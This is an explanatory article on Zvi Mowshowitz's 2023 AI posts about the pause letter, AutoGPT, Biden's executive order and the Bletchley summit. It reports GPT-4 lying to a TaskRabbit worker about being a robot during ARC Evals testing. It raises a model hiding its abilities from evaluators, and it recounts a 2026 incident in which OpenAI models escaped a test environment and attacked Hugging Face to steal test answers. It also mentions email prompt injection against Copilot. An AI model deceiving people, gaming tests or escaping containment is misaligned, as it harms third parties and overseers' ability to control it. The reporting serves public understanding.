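# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On" posts about AI in 2023

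## What were the "On" posts, and how did they differ from the weekly roundups?

Early in 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz began covering artificial intelligence on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, in a numbered weekly roundup titled "AI #1", "AI #2" and so on. He also gave some documents, products and events a long post of their own, usually with a title that began with "On". The "On" posts of 2023 cover an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, a program that turned a chatbot into a self-directed agent, a US executive order, an international summit and the safety policies of the leading AI companies.

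### From Covid to AI

In a welcome post for new subscribers, updated in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) recounts that his blog started out with thinking and rationality, then pivoted to Covid and then to AI. The weekly AI roundups took their format from his Covid posts. He wrote the first weekly Covid post on 17 April 2020 without intending a series, but he continued them for years before the AI roundups began.

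The switch was recent when Mowshowitz wrote the first "On" post in the table below, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, at the end of March 2023. He says in the post that he had started writing about AI less than two months earlier, so the coverage began in about February. He mentioned this in response to a suggestion that the letter's organisers should have consulted more widely first. Given the pace of events, he thought two extra months was a lot to ask.

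Mowshowitz considers himself a rationalist, part of a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky hoped that people who learned to think well in general would also think well about AI. The community's forum, LessWrong, carries full copies of Mowshowitz's posts, but Mowshowitz (2023) tells its readers in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* that the primary version is on the newsletter platform Substack. He keeps a third version on WordPress. The copies can differ because he often corrects a post after emailing it. He advises readers on the blog's "about" page to click through to the website if they want the most accurate text.

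The posts rely on a few concepts. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humanity. Mowshowitz calls concern about this risk "NotKillEveryoneism" to distinguish it from worries about jobs or misinformation. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, which in spring 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count it before testing the finished model, which makes it a convenient way to decide when rules apply.

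A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as copying itself or helping to make a weapon. ARC Evals, now called METR, ran such tests on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's model, Claude. The group also helped Anthropic write its responsible scaling policy (RSP), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. In an RSP, a company states which model capabilities require which safeguards, and when it would pause.

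### The posts of 2023

In December 2023, Mowshowitz listed eleven of his AI posts as his best. Six of them have "On" titles, and none is a weekly roundup. Four of the six are about a product, document or event from that year: *On AutoGPT*, *On the Executive Order*, *On the UK Summit* and *On RSPs*. The pause-letter post is not on the list, and *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* came out eight days after the list did.

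Two of the dates are firm. LessWrong's index page *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) dates the RSP post to 5 December, and the audio edition of Mowshowitz (2023), *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, dates that post to 21 December. The other dates are inferences from what the posts mention. In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz says he spent Halloween reading the order, which suggests a date of 1 November. The pause letter was public by 29 March, when the first supporters were commenting in the online discussion thread *FLI open letter* (2023).

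| "On" post | Published | Subject | Companion posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* | End of March 2023 | Open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | A promised post on Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* |
| *On AutoGPT* | April 2023 | AutoGPT, a program that turns GPT-4 into an agent | "AI #6" |
| *On the Executive Order* | About 1 November 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 | A separate post of reactions |
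| *On the UK Summit* | November 2023 | The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | *On RSPs* |
| *On RSPs* | 5 December 2023 | The safety policies that AI companies submitted for the summit | "AI #35", *On the UK Summit* |
| *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* | 21 December 2023 | OpenAI's policy for rating and limiting catastrophic risks from its models | *On RSPs* |

The table may be incomplete, because Mowshowitz's list of favourites includes two more undated "On" posts about AI, one on interest rates and one on Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin". Some titles also differ between sites. The post he lists as *On RSPs* appears on LessWrong as *On 'Responsible Scaling Policies' (RSPs)*, and the web address of the pause-letter post there omits the words "AI-Risk".

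"On" was a titling habit more than a series. Mowshowitz also used it for subjects far from AI, as in *On Car Seats as Contraception*, and didn't use it for some of the year's largest AI stories. He covered the release of GPT-4 in a weekly roundup. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in November, he pieced together what had happened in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, which he later recommended as the one post to read for anyone who had come for AI. He titled his post on Google's new model *Gemini 1.0*.

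### How he put a post together

The post on the pause letter shows the method most clearly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mowshowitz reprinted the whole letter, since it was short, and then discussed it by topic: the dangers it conflated, what six months would change, what real safety protocols would involve, the standard of proof for new systems, and the call for regulators. Then, in a section headed "Overall Take", he said he was positive about the letter.

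The rest of the post, about half of it, covered other people's reactions to the letter. He listed supporters, with their reasons where he knew them. He sorted the objections into seven he considered reasonable and nine he considered weak, then answered critics by name, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. One of the seven reasonable objections was his own, which he added because he thought it was a real point against the letter and had not seen anyone make it explicitly.

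The executive order runs to a little under 20,000 words, so Mowshowitz covered it in two parts, after an opening summary of takeaways. In the first, he commented on the White House's fact sheet before reading the order, then revised his comments to reflect what the order contained. The second is a close reading of the order, section by section. He told readers that they could read either part, both or neither.

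*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* again opens with the verdict, in eight numbered points that Mowshowitz promises to repeat at the end. He mostly paraphrases OpenAI's definitions of its risk levels, marking the paraphrases as his own, and quotes in full the definitions whose exact wording he wants readers to see. By the end of the year, a reader could get his judgement from the first screen, whereas in March it had come seventh in a list of ten sections.

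AutoGPT was software, so Mowshowitz had no text to go through and organized *On AutoGPT* around questions: how the program works, what anyone had accomplished with it, what later versions might do, and whether people should encourage such work. He also replied at length to an essay by the writer Sarah Constantin on why she did not expect AI catastrophe soon.

His quotations are not always verbatim. According to the "about" page, he fixes obvious typos, moves paragraph breaks, condenses for length and sometimes turns running text into a numbered list, usually without marking the change. He uses an ellipsis for a cut and square brackets for a paraphrase. He tells readers to check the original where the wording matters.

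All of this took time, and he often chose to publish sooner instead. He took up the FLI letter before Yudkowsky's *Time* essay because he wanted to be quick, and he posted his analysis while he was still thinking the matter through. He explained that events were moving fast and "good thoughts now seem better than great thoughts next week". The order came out on Monday 30 October and the summit opened two days later, as Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* (2023) records, so Mowshowitz's guide to the order appeared at about the time delegates were arriving at Bletchley. OpenAI (2023) dated its Preparedness Framework 18 December, and his post followed three days later. Anthropic released its RSP in September, but the "On" post about it didn't come until December.

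Mowshowitz accepts some errors so that he can publish quickly. He writes that he cannot fully fact-check everything because he is in a hurry and verification takes effort, and that he is not sure whether he makes too many mistakes or too few. He asks readers to point out mistakes, and he corrects the online version.

### What the roundups did instead

A weekly roundup is organised by theme and has to cover whatever happened in AI that week. It starts with the practical uses of language models and where they fall short, then covers everyday harms and benefits, new products and deals, and, towards the end, catastrophic and existential risk and the public debate about them. Mowshowitz uses bold in the table of contents to mark the sections he thinks are most important, and expects most readers to read only the sections that interest them.

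He also used the roundup to decide which subjects deserved fuller treatment. In *AI #21*, from July 2023, he listed four he had not yet dealt with: the release of Meta's model Llama 2, the plans of Elon Musk's company xAI, a profile of Anthropic in *Vox*, and claims that GPT-4 was getting worse. Each might get its own post or wait for the following week, depending on what he found.

AutoGPT is an example of a subject that moved from a weekly roundup to an "On" post. Mowshowitz first described it in "AI #6", in a short section called "Your AI Not an Agent? There, I Fixed It." He thought then that a venture capitalist who could not code had made it in a few days. The "On" post extended his argument and corrected this mistake. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards had created AutoGPT, and the venture capitalist had used GPT-4 to write the code for a similar program, which Mowshowitz called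 BabyGPT.

The roundups played a larger part in Mowshowitz's coverage of responsible scaling policies. "AI #35: Responsible Scaling Policies" came out weeks before the "On" post. He had meant to publish the longer "On" post directly after the Bletchley summit, where the companies' policies were a main topic. In his post on the summit he promised it for the following week, but it came about a month later. By then he had already made some of its main criticisms in the roundups. The "On" post collected them and added a reading of what each company had submitted.

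Mowshowitz covered the executive order in two posts. One described only what he saw in the document, because he wanted a "clean reference going forward", and the other covered the reactions. He had earlier covered the pause letter and the reactions to it in a single post. Separating the two let a reader in 2024 look up what the order required without reading through a week of online dispute.

The main practical difference between the two formats is that the "On" posts are more durable. Each has one subject and a title a reader can search for. Mowshowitz says in his 2026 update that many sections of the old weekly posts are still highly relevant, but that someone would have to go through them to work out which.

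### Readers and reception

LessWrong gives each post a score, a total of readers' weighted votes. In May 2026 LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* page showed 66 points and 10 comments for "AI #35", against 49 points and 3 comments for the "On" post on the same subject. Other writers drew much larger responses:

| Post on RSPs | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation" | 220 | 34 |
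| Holden Karnofsky, "We're Not Ready" | 200 | 33 |
| Evan Hubinger, "RSPs are pauses done right" | 164 | 77 |
| simeon_c, "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" | 123 | 35 |
| Mowshowitz, "AI #35" | 66 | 10 |
| Mowshowitz, "On 'Responsible Scaling Policies' (RSPs)" | 49 | 3 |

Timing probably explains part of the gap. LessWrong users were already arguing about RSPs in late October, and the "On" post, which the site lists as a 37-minute read, came out in December. But the scores are a poor guide to how many people read either post, because they leave out everyone who read on Substack, by email or on WordPress. "AI #35" also covered a week of other news, so some of its votes may have had nothing to do with RSPs, and readers can vote for a post without agreeing with it or finishing it.

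Recommendations are better evidence of what the posts were for. In January 2024 the LessWrong user Akash published *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, which gave opinions on the framework with little summary and referred readers unfamiliar with it to Mowshowitz's post. On LessWrong, a commenter who had helped push for the pause letter endorsed almost all of the points in Mowshowitz's post about it. The commenter was a party to the dispute, but the endorsement also suggests that Mowshowitz understood what the letter's backers were trying to do. By Mowshowitz's own account, his most visited post is about car seats, not AI.

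The most common complaint is about length, and Mowshowitz makes it himself. He calls his writing intimidating and often dense, and tells readers to choose the parts that interest them and not to be afraid of making cuts. One admirer, who had followed him since the early Covid posts, replied to the welcome post that the AI roundups were "massive" and that he had given up on reading every post, though he attributed this to the subject. The heavy quotation also caused a technical problem. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mowshowitz said he still had no good solution, and gave anyone permission to make versions of his posts with the quotations included as text.

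## What did Mowshowitz make of GPT-4, the pause letter and AutoGPT?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Mowshowitz gave his main reading of the model in the following week's roundup, *AI #4*, where four of the 33 sections cover OpenAI's safety paper.

OpenAI had chosen training methods whose results it could forecast from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. Mowshowitz thought the company had probably given up some performance to do this, and he counted it as real safety work. He was less happy with the final stage of training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Before that stage, the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Afterwards, the model was over- and underconfident in much the same way people are. He also expected users to keep finding ways around the model's refusals, whatever OpenAI did.

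### A rehearsal for a safety test

ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The testers placed the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment.

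OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet able to replicate on its own. Mowshowitz objected to the word "probably", comparing it to running an experiment that probably won't ignite the atmosphere. He argued that developers should not deploy a model until they can say something close to "definitely".

Mowshowitz returned to ARC Evals' test of GPT-4 the following week, in his post on the pause letter, and called it too early, too little and too late. It was too early because ARC Evals had worked with a weaker version than the one released. The final model could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI let it use plug-ins, which connect it to outside services. The test was too little because the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and had put less effort into making it an agent than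 he expected the public to put in within a week. If GPT-4 had been dangerous enough to fail, the test would also have come too late, because training such a model would already have been unsafe and the model might have recognised the test and hidden its abilities.

He was still glad the test took place. Paul Christiano, who headed ARC Evals' parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, described the exercise as practice in running evaluations, and Mowshowitz agreed. He thought the habit was worth forming early, since even a much better test would cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model.

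Mowshowitz worried more about the plug-ins than about GPT-4 itself. In *AI #5* he noted that one of them could connect GPT-4 to all of a user's accounts, including email, and joked that OpenAI had shown restraint by waiting a full week. Under the heading *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, he acknowledged that OpenAI ran the code GPT-4 wrote in a sealed environment without internet access. But a user could get around that restriction with a different plug-in.

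OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the release would affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI released it anyway, and within weeks thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models.

### The case for the pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and has 31,810 signatures. Its signatories wanted a public and verifiable six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, and they wanted it to include every major developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments would impose a pause. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new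 regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

Mowshowitz supported the letter even though he expected very little from the pause. Labs could spend the six months collecting data, improving their techniques and building products on GPT-4, then train the next model with nearly half a year's worth of improvements. He therefore thought that anyone who predicted great damage to progress had misunderstood the proposal. He also did not claim that the delay would prevent a disaster, because he did not think GPT-5 was likely to threaten humanity.

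Mowshowitz wanted the pause to give labs practice in coordinating. If they stopped together once, they would have some reason to trust each other when stopping mattered more. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that coordination has to begin when it still seems premature, and pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for DNA research.

He also thought the signatories were right to target the training of frontier models, which is slow and expensive and requires specialised chips and scarce expertise. By his count, at most four organisations could have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months. Once a model exists, a small group can build almost anything on top of it, and if its files leak, as those of Meta's Llama did, nobody can recall it.

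One weakness in his argument is that if the labs would have given up almost nothing by pausing, their agreement would have been poor evidence that they would accept a pause that required them to give up a lot. He thought the pause had little chance of happening, and no lab paused.

Mowshowitz complained that the pause letter's signatories had grouped propaganda and job losses with the loss of human control over the future, because he thought these problems needed very different responses. He was sure they had done it deliberately, since a training pause is the one readily available step that helps with both kinds of problem.

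The standard of proof bothered him more. According to the letter, developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects "will be positive" and the risks manageable. Mowshowitz doubted that any technology with wide social effects could meet this standard, and thought requiring it came close to a ban. He would instead have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish a risk assessment before deployment. He thought a full halt was reasonable to want, but wanted people who favoured one to ask for it openly. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute did so, in a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures.

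### The critics

Mowshowitz called the economist Tyler Cowen the "de facto opposition leader". Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023) that the signatories of the pause letter had ignored how governments actually behave. He asked whether a new AI regulator would be any better than the Centers for Disease Control, and quoted the Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. He also doubted that anyone could stop progress in AI while continuing to improve safety testing.

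Mowshowitz answered that a short open letter cannot contain a full political plan, just as a call for a ceasefire need not include the later trade agreement. This is a fair reply to the demand for detail. He was less convincing when he wrote that the pause was not a government programme and that nobody had suggested enforcing it politically, because the signatories had asked for political enforcement if the labs failed to act. Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, added that even a voluntary pause would attract Congress and regulators, and asked what proof would ever be enough to end it. Mowshowitz had already made the same complaint about the letter's standard of proof.

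The AI researcher Matthew Barnett worried about a hardware overhang. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a ban on large training runs. When the ban ended, companies could jump straight to much more capable models, which would be harder to make safe than models that improved in small steps. Barnett also feared that a pause would shrink OpenAI's lead and tempt it to cut corners, and he thought a delay might be more valuable later, when systems were closer to being dangerous. Mowshowitz accepted the overhang argument for long pauses but thought six months was too short for it to matter. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI led in the ways that mattered. He also doubted that anyone would know when AI was one step from danger, which makes it risky to wait until then to pause.

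Scott Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, said he might support a pause after a single major tragedy caused by generative AI, but first put four questions to the signatories. Mowshowitz had an answer to each:

| Aaronson's question | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press or the internet? | No, if the reason is existential risk. The letter's other worries do invite the comparison. |
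| Why six months? | Six weeks is too short to achieve anything, and nobody would agree to six years. |
| When would it be safe to resume? | When robust checks show that models are nowhere near dangerous thresholds. He did not require mathematical proof. |
| How can people who mocked GPT now call it dangerous? | He had not mocked it. GPT-4 impressed him, and he worried about its successors. |

The answer on when to resume is the least complete, because it depends on tests that did not exist. Mowshowitz had just explained why the one real attempt at such a test would have failed in most of the cases that mattered.

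Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because it did not go far enough. In an essay that *Time* published on 29 March, he called for an international ban on large training runs, backed by force if necessary. In a separate post about the essay, Mowshowitz rejected the claim that Yudkowsky had called for violence or a nuclear strike. He argued that the proposal was the only sane one for someone who shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. Mowshowitz was less certain of doom, but strongly endorsed global limits on the size of training runs.

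### AutoGPT and the agent overhang

AutoGPT appeared within weeks of GPT-4. A user gave it a goal, and the program had GPT-4 write a list of tasks, rank them and carry them out, using plug-ins to browse the web. The program saved the results in an external memory, checked its progress, added new tasks and reranked the list. ARC Evals had built a similar loop for its test, and Mowshowitz had warned in March that many people would soon try the same thing with more effort.

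AutoGPT became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Mowshowitz wrote that it had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he softened this slightly. Some users found it faster than ordinary GPT-4 for market research. Otherwise it lost focus, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. He also noticed that few people were showing off results.

Mowshowitz was nevertheless glad that people were building AutoGPT. GPT-4 by itself had no goals, and he thought that in an ideal world people might keep even much stronger models that way and simply ask them questions. But people were going to turn models into agents, and someone had already made ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. He thought it was better to build agents while models were weak, because people would then meet slightly more capable agents each year and could learn from the failures. If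 nobody tried until models were far stronger, dangerous agents would appear all at once. This agent overhang has the same structure as Barnett's hardware overhang, because in both cases waiting leads to a sudden jump later.

Mowshowitz wanted people to use the time for experiments. One idea was to put an agent into a large online game, tell it to gather gold, and see whether it tried to take over the game's economy. He cautioned that an AI able to do this might also look for ways to win outside the game, so researchers should not assume the experiment was contained.

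The writer Sarah Constantin doubted that programs like AutoGPT could ever become true agents. She agreed that a powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten humanity and be very hard to stop, but she did not expect one in the 2020s and thought one unlikely in the 2030s. She thought current systems lacked a causal model of the world, meaning an understanding of what would happen if they acted differently. She also thought they could not keep a goal when their way of describing the world changed.

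Mowshowitz thought that a good enough model of the world would have to include causes, so better AI models would learn about causes without anyone designing them to. He expected that years of tinkering with the surrounding code would make goals about as stable as they are in people. He was most confident in rejecting her view that the financial incentive to solve these problems was weak. He wrote that if agents remained out of reach, it would be because the problem was very hard, not because nobody had looked for a solution.

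### How the predictions turned out

Mowshowitz ended *On AutoGPT* with a long list of predictions. He apologised for leaving out most of the dates, because he could not tell whether to think in weeks, months or years. He also warned that "All of this will look silly and wrong", probably by the end of May.

Enthusiasm for connecting chatbots to other software faded quickly. By June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that plug-ins had not found a market, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*. Useful agents and serious incidents both took longer to arrive.

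The most serious came in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on models with their safeguards switched off, and the models left the test environment and attacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that an unreleased model broke in to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was theirs.

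| Prediction in April 2023 | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT and similar programs will stay limited and overhyped, with no run of major successes or incidents | "Short term" | Plug-ins struggled in 2023, and AutoGPT did not become a widely used work tool | Right |
| The first successful agents will do bounded tasks, with people checking the work | None | Coding agents led the way. Claude Code, launched in 2025, asks by default before it changes files | Right |
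| Economic effects will begin with models at about the level of GPT-4.5 | About a year, if such models are slow to come | GPT-4.5 and Claude Code both came out in February 2025 | Right about the level, too early on the date |
| Prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an AI system, will be a major problem | None | In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click | Right |
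| Agents that nobody can control or shut down will be loose on the internet | End of 2023 | No known case by the deadline. The 2026 escape happened during a test, and Hugging Face detected it | Wrong |
| Agents built on GPT-5 will be much more robust and "a lot scarier" | None | GPT-5.5 turned 120 of 898 real software flaws into working attacks in a 2026 benchmark, as Willison reports | Right |
| Evaluators of a GPT-5-level model will find something alarming, and the company will add safeguards and release it anyway | GPT-5 | METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 and judged a catastrophe from its autonomous abilities unlikely | Wrong for GPT-5 |
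| Popular game worlds full of AI characters will appear, with many more in 2024 | Within a year | No such hit in 2023 or 2024. The 2025 life simulation *inZOI* offered language-model characters as an experimental option | Wrong |

He predicted well how agents would work and fail, but his timing was poor. The Copilot case also counts against his forecast that most people would stick with office tools from Microsoft and Google because these would be "known to be safe". The researchers got into Microsoft's tool through email, the route he had warned about for homemade agents. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers.

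The prediction about evaluators is hard to apply to later models because it depends on what people would once have considered reason to stop a release. No company had written down such criteria by April 2023.

Mowshowitz was clearly right about the money. Constantin's forecast still has years to run. In the attack on Hugging Face, the model found its own way to a high score through several steps nobody had planned, which is hard to reconcile with her view of such systems as pale imitations of agents. But the attack does not show that a model can keep a goal when its understanding of the world changes.

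### Did the warnings come in time?

The July incident was the kind of alarm Mowshowitz had hoped for, a frightening failure that did not cause a catastrophe. It also confirmed two of his worries from 2023. The model treated the world outside the test as a way to win, as he had feared an agent might do in a game. And the harm occurred during an evaluation, before release, so a rule that applied only to deployment would not have prevented it.

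In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written at the end of July 2026, Mowshowitz says that before the attack he would have opposed forcing all labs to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor and it was too soon. After the attack, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with how its models behave. He noted that Altman had said the company had partly done this.

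The letter he was writing about was signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz had supported the 2023 letter for a similar reason, that people should prepare to coordinate before they need to, but that letter also demanded an immediate pause. He called the new letter the most important open letter in years. The incident doesn't fully explain it, since the signatories' stated concern was that AI might soon automate AI research, though some mentioned recent events when they explained why they had signed.

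So the alarms led to a partial halt at one company and much broader support for preparing a slowdown, but the signatories wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace development across the frontier. The agent-overhang argument also left out a drawback. Automated AI research depends on capable agents, and years of public tinkering probably helped to bring them about sooner. Mowshowitz had assumed in 2023 that people would build agents whatever anyone advised, in which case encouraging them did little harm. If encouragement did speed up their development, it also reduced the time he wanted for learning from the failures.

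## How did Mowshowitz read Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley summit?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it. Biden's order covered many topics, including weapons, cybersecurity, visas, housing discrimination and robocalls. Mowshowitz concluded that it mostly required reports, almost all from within the government, and that other officials would then write reports about those.

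He found one large exception. Companies that trained the most powerful models would have to tell the government what they were doing.

### The duty to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register (2023) text defines this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model must also be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

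Developers had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behaviour. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for self-replication.

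Biden also set numerical thresholds, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce wrote better criteria:

| Threshold | Applied to | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations in training | Any model | About five times the rumoured figure for GPT-4 |
| More than 10^23 operations in training | Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | About a third of the figure for GPT-3 |
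| 10^20 operations per second | Computing clusters in a single data centre | Roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

The rumour about GPT-4 comes from Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* (2023), and the chip estimate comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes.

Mowshowitz also quotes a calculation by a Twitter user, George Mathew, that relates the thresholds to each other. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so the same cluster could repeat it in about 52 minutes. Mathew assumed that the chips always run at their theoretical maximum, which real training runs do not achieve. At 40% of the maximum, reaching 10^26 would take about 29 days. Anyone with a cluster large enough to report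 could still train a reportable model within weeks, so the government would also have learned from a list of the clusters who could train one.

A company above the threshold could carry on as before once it had reported. Mowshowitz pointed out that even a developer that gave its model away could comply. If asked how it protected the model's parameters, it could answer that it had posted them on a file-sharing network.

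### What he liked and disliked

Mowshowitz had been arguing for a threshold of about 10^26. He thought Biden's numbers were well chosen, because lower ones would have met more opposition and higher ones would have covered too little. He believed that probably no existing model met the threshold, except possibly GPT-4, but that the next generation plausibly would. He also wrote that any model that passed 10^26 and improved on its predecessors would pose substantial existential risk. If so, requiring a report was a very small response, but he defended it as a first step.

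He praised two other parts of the order. One aimed to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders so that nobody could easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. Agencies that fund biology would make screening a condition of their grants. He thought this would be worth doing even if nobody ever built another AI system. The other part aimed to make it easier for AI experts to get visas. He accepted that bringing more of them to the United States would speed up AI development, but he still thought it was right, and he wanted the same for skilled people in every field.

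Mowshowitz thought the order's "big mistake" was its definition of AI. Biden had taken the definition from an existing law, and it covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Mowshowitz asked what would happen if a system generated its own objectives, since the definition might then exclude the systems he feared most. He also wondered whether it covered an automated toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and judged it better than the official one.

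He was happier with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, apart from the minimum size. He read "tens of billions" as at least 20 billion parameters, and joked about developers releasing models with 19 billion to avoid meeting the definition.

Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry. Mowshowitz disliked this but objected only mildly. Understanding AI pointed out that presidents had become used to invoking the act for domestic problems. Donald Trump had used it for masks and ventilators, and Biden for baby formula.

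Mowshowitz was more bothered that Biden's officials left China off their list of partner countries on AI. As far as he could tell, they did so because nobody had asked China. The order also mentioned threats to national security but not existential risk.

Mowshowitz was happy with the order overall, though he called it "only the foundation for potential future action". He warned that people could mistake it for real action, and that it might then crowd out the laws he wanted.

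### Would reports turn into regulation?

In a companion post, Mowshowitz collected other people's reactions to the order. Most people who worried about AI risk were cautiously optimistic. Many opponents of regulation were furious, and he wondered whether some of them had read the same order he had.

The critics' best argument was that reporting duties tend to grow. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch, so a fixed threshold would eventually catch small companies. He added that governments usually make reporting more burdensome over time. He wanted to regulate applications of AI, such as medical products, rather than the underlying models. Others pointed to the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, which began with modest aims and became a heavy burden on researchers.

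Mowshowitz said he was unusually sympathetic. He thought this kind of growth was strangling much of the economy and would gladly have fought it almost anywhere else. With AI, however, he thought everyone might die, and the critics' only alternative was to do nothing. He answered Ng's point about pocket watches by saying that if a future model above the threshold were plainly harmless, its developer could report it in a sentence or two. But better algorithms would also let 10^26 operations produce more capability each year, so the government might one day need to lower the threshold.

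Mowshowitz still thought, as he had in his post on the pause letter, that training was easier to control than applications. A government that regulated applications would have to monitor what everyone typed into every general-purpose model.

These are good arguments for regulating training, but they don't show that the critics were wrong about where the reports would lead. Mowshowitz himself hoped they would lead to a law requiring developers to prove that highly capable models were safe, though he wrote that he did not expect an undue burden to develop. One reader replied that such a burden was "a guarantee". Another noted that people who fear AI want to act before it becomes dangerous, and that opponents of regulation were applying the same logic to the government.

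A commenter on LessWrong made the opposite complaint, that 10^26 was unreasonably high for a rule that only required companies to inform the government. The commenter argued that reporting was a small burden, and that companies that had said their technology could cause extinction could hardly object to disclosing their plans. Mowshowitz replied that the reaction would have been quite bad if the rule had immediately affected anyone beyond the major labs, and the fury at even the high threshold supports him. He thought a much lower threshold would have been a strategic error and a very hard sell to the Biden administration, though he allowed that he might be wrong.

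A reader of the original post feared that AI companies would now tell the public not to worry because they were already regulated. Mowshowitz did not answer, but the concern resembles his own warning about crowding out other action.

### The Bletchley summit

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Mowshowitz's complaint about China was out of date almost immediately, because a Chinese vice minister spoke at the summit alongside the US commerce secretary, and China signed the closing statement, the Bletchley Declaration, with 27 other countries and the European Union. Mowshowitz covered this in *On the UK Summit* under the heading "Someone Picked Up the Phone".

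He reprinted the whole declaration with comments. He thought much of it was unobjectionable filler, but the governments had acknowledged that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They had also treated those models separately from ordinary AI, promising to cooperate on frontier risks while leaving each country to regulate ordinary AI in its own way. He wrote that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear that they would get this far.

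Mowshowitz was more impressed by a separate statement from Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. They called AI a possible existential risk in the coming decades. They proposed compulsory registration of models above a certain capability level, "red lines" that would trigger an immediate shutdown, and a requirement that leading developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Mowshowitz called the statement "the real thing", though he didn't know how much influence the Chinese signatories had.

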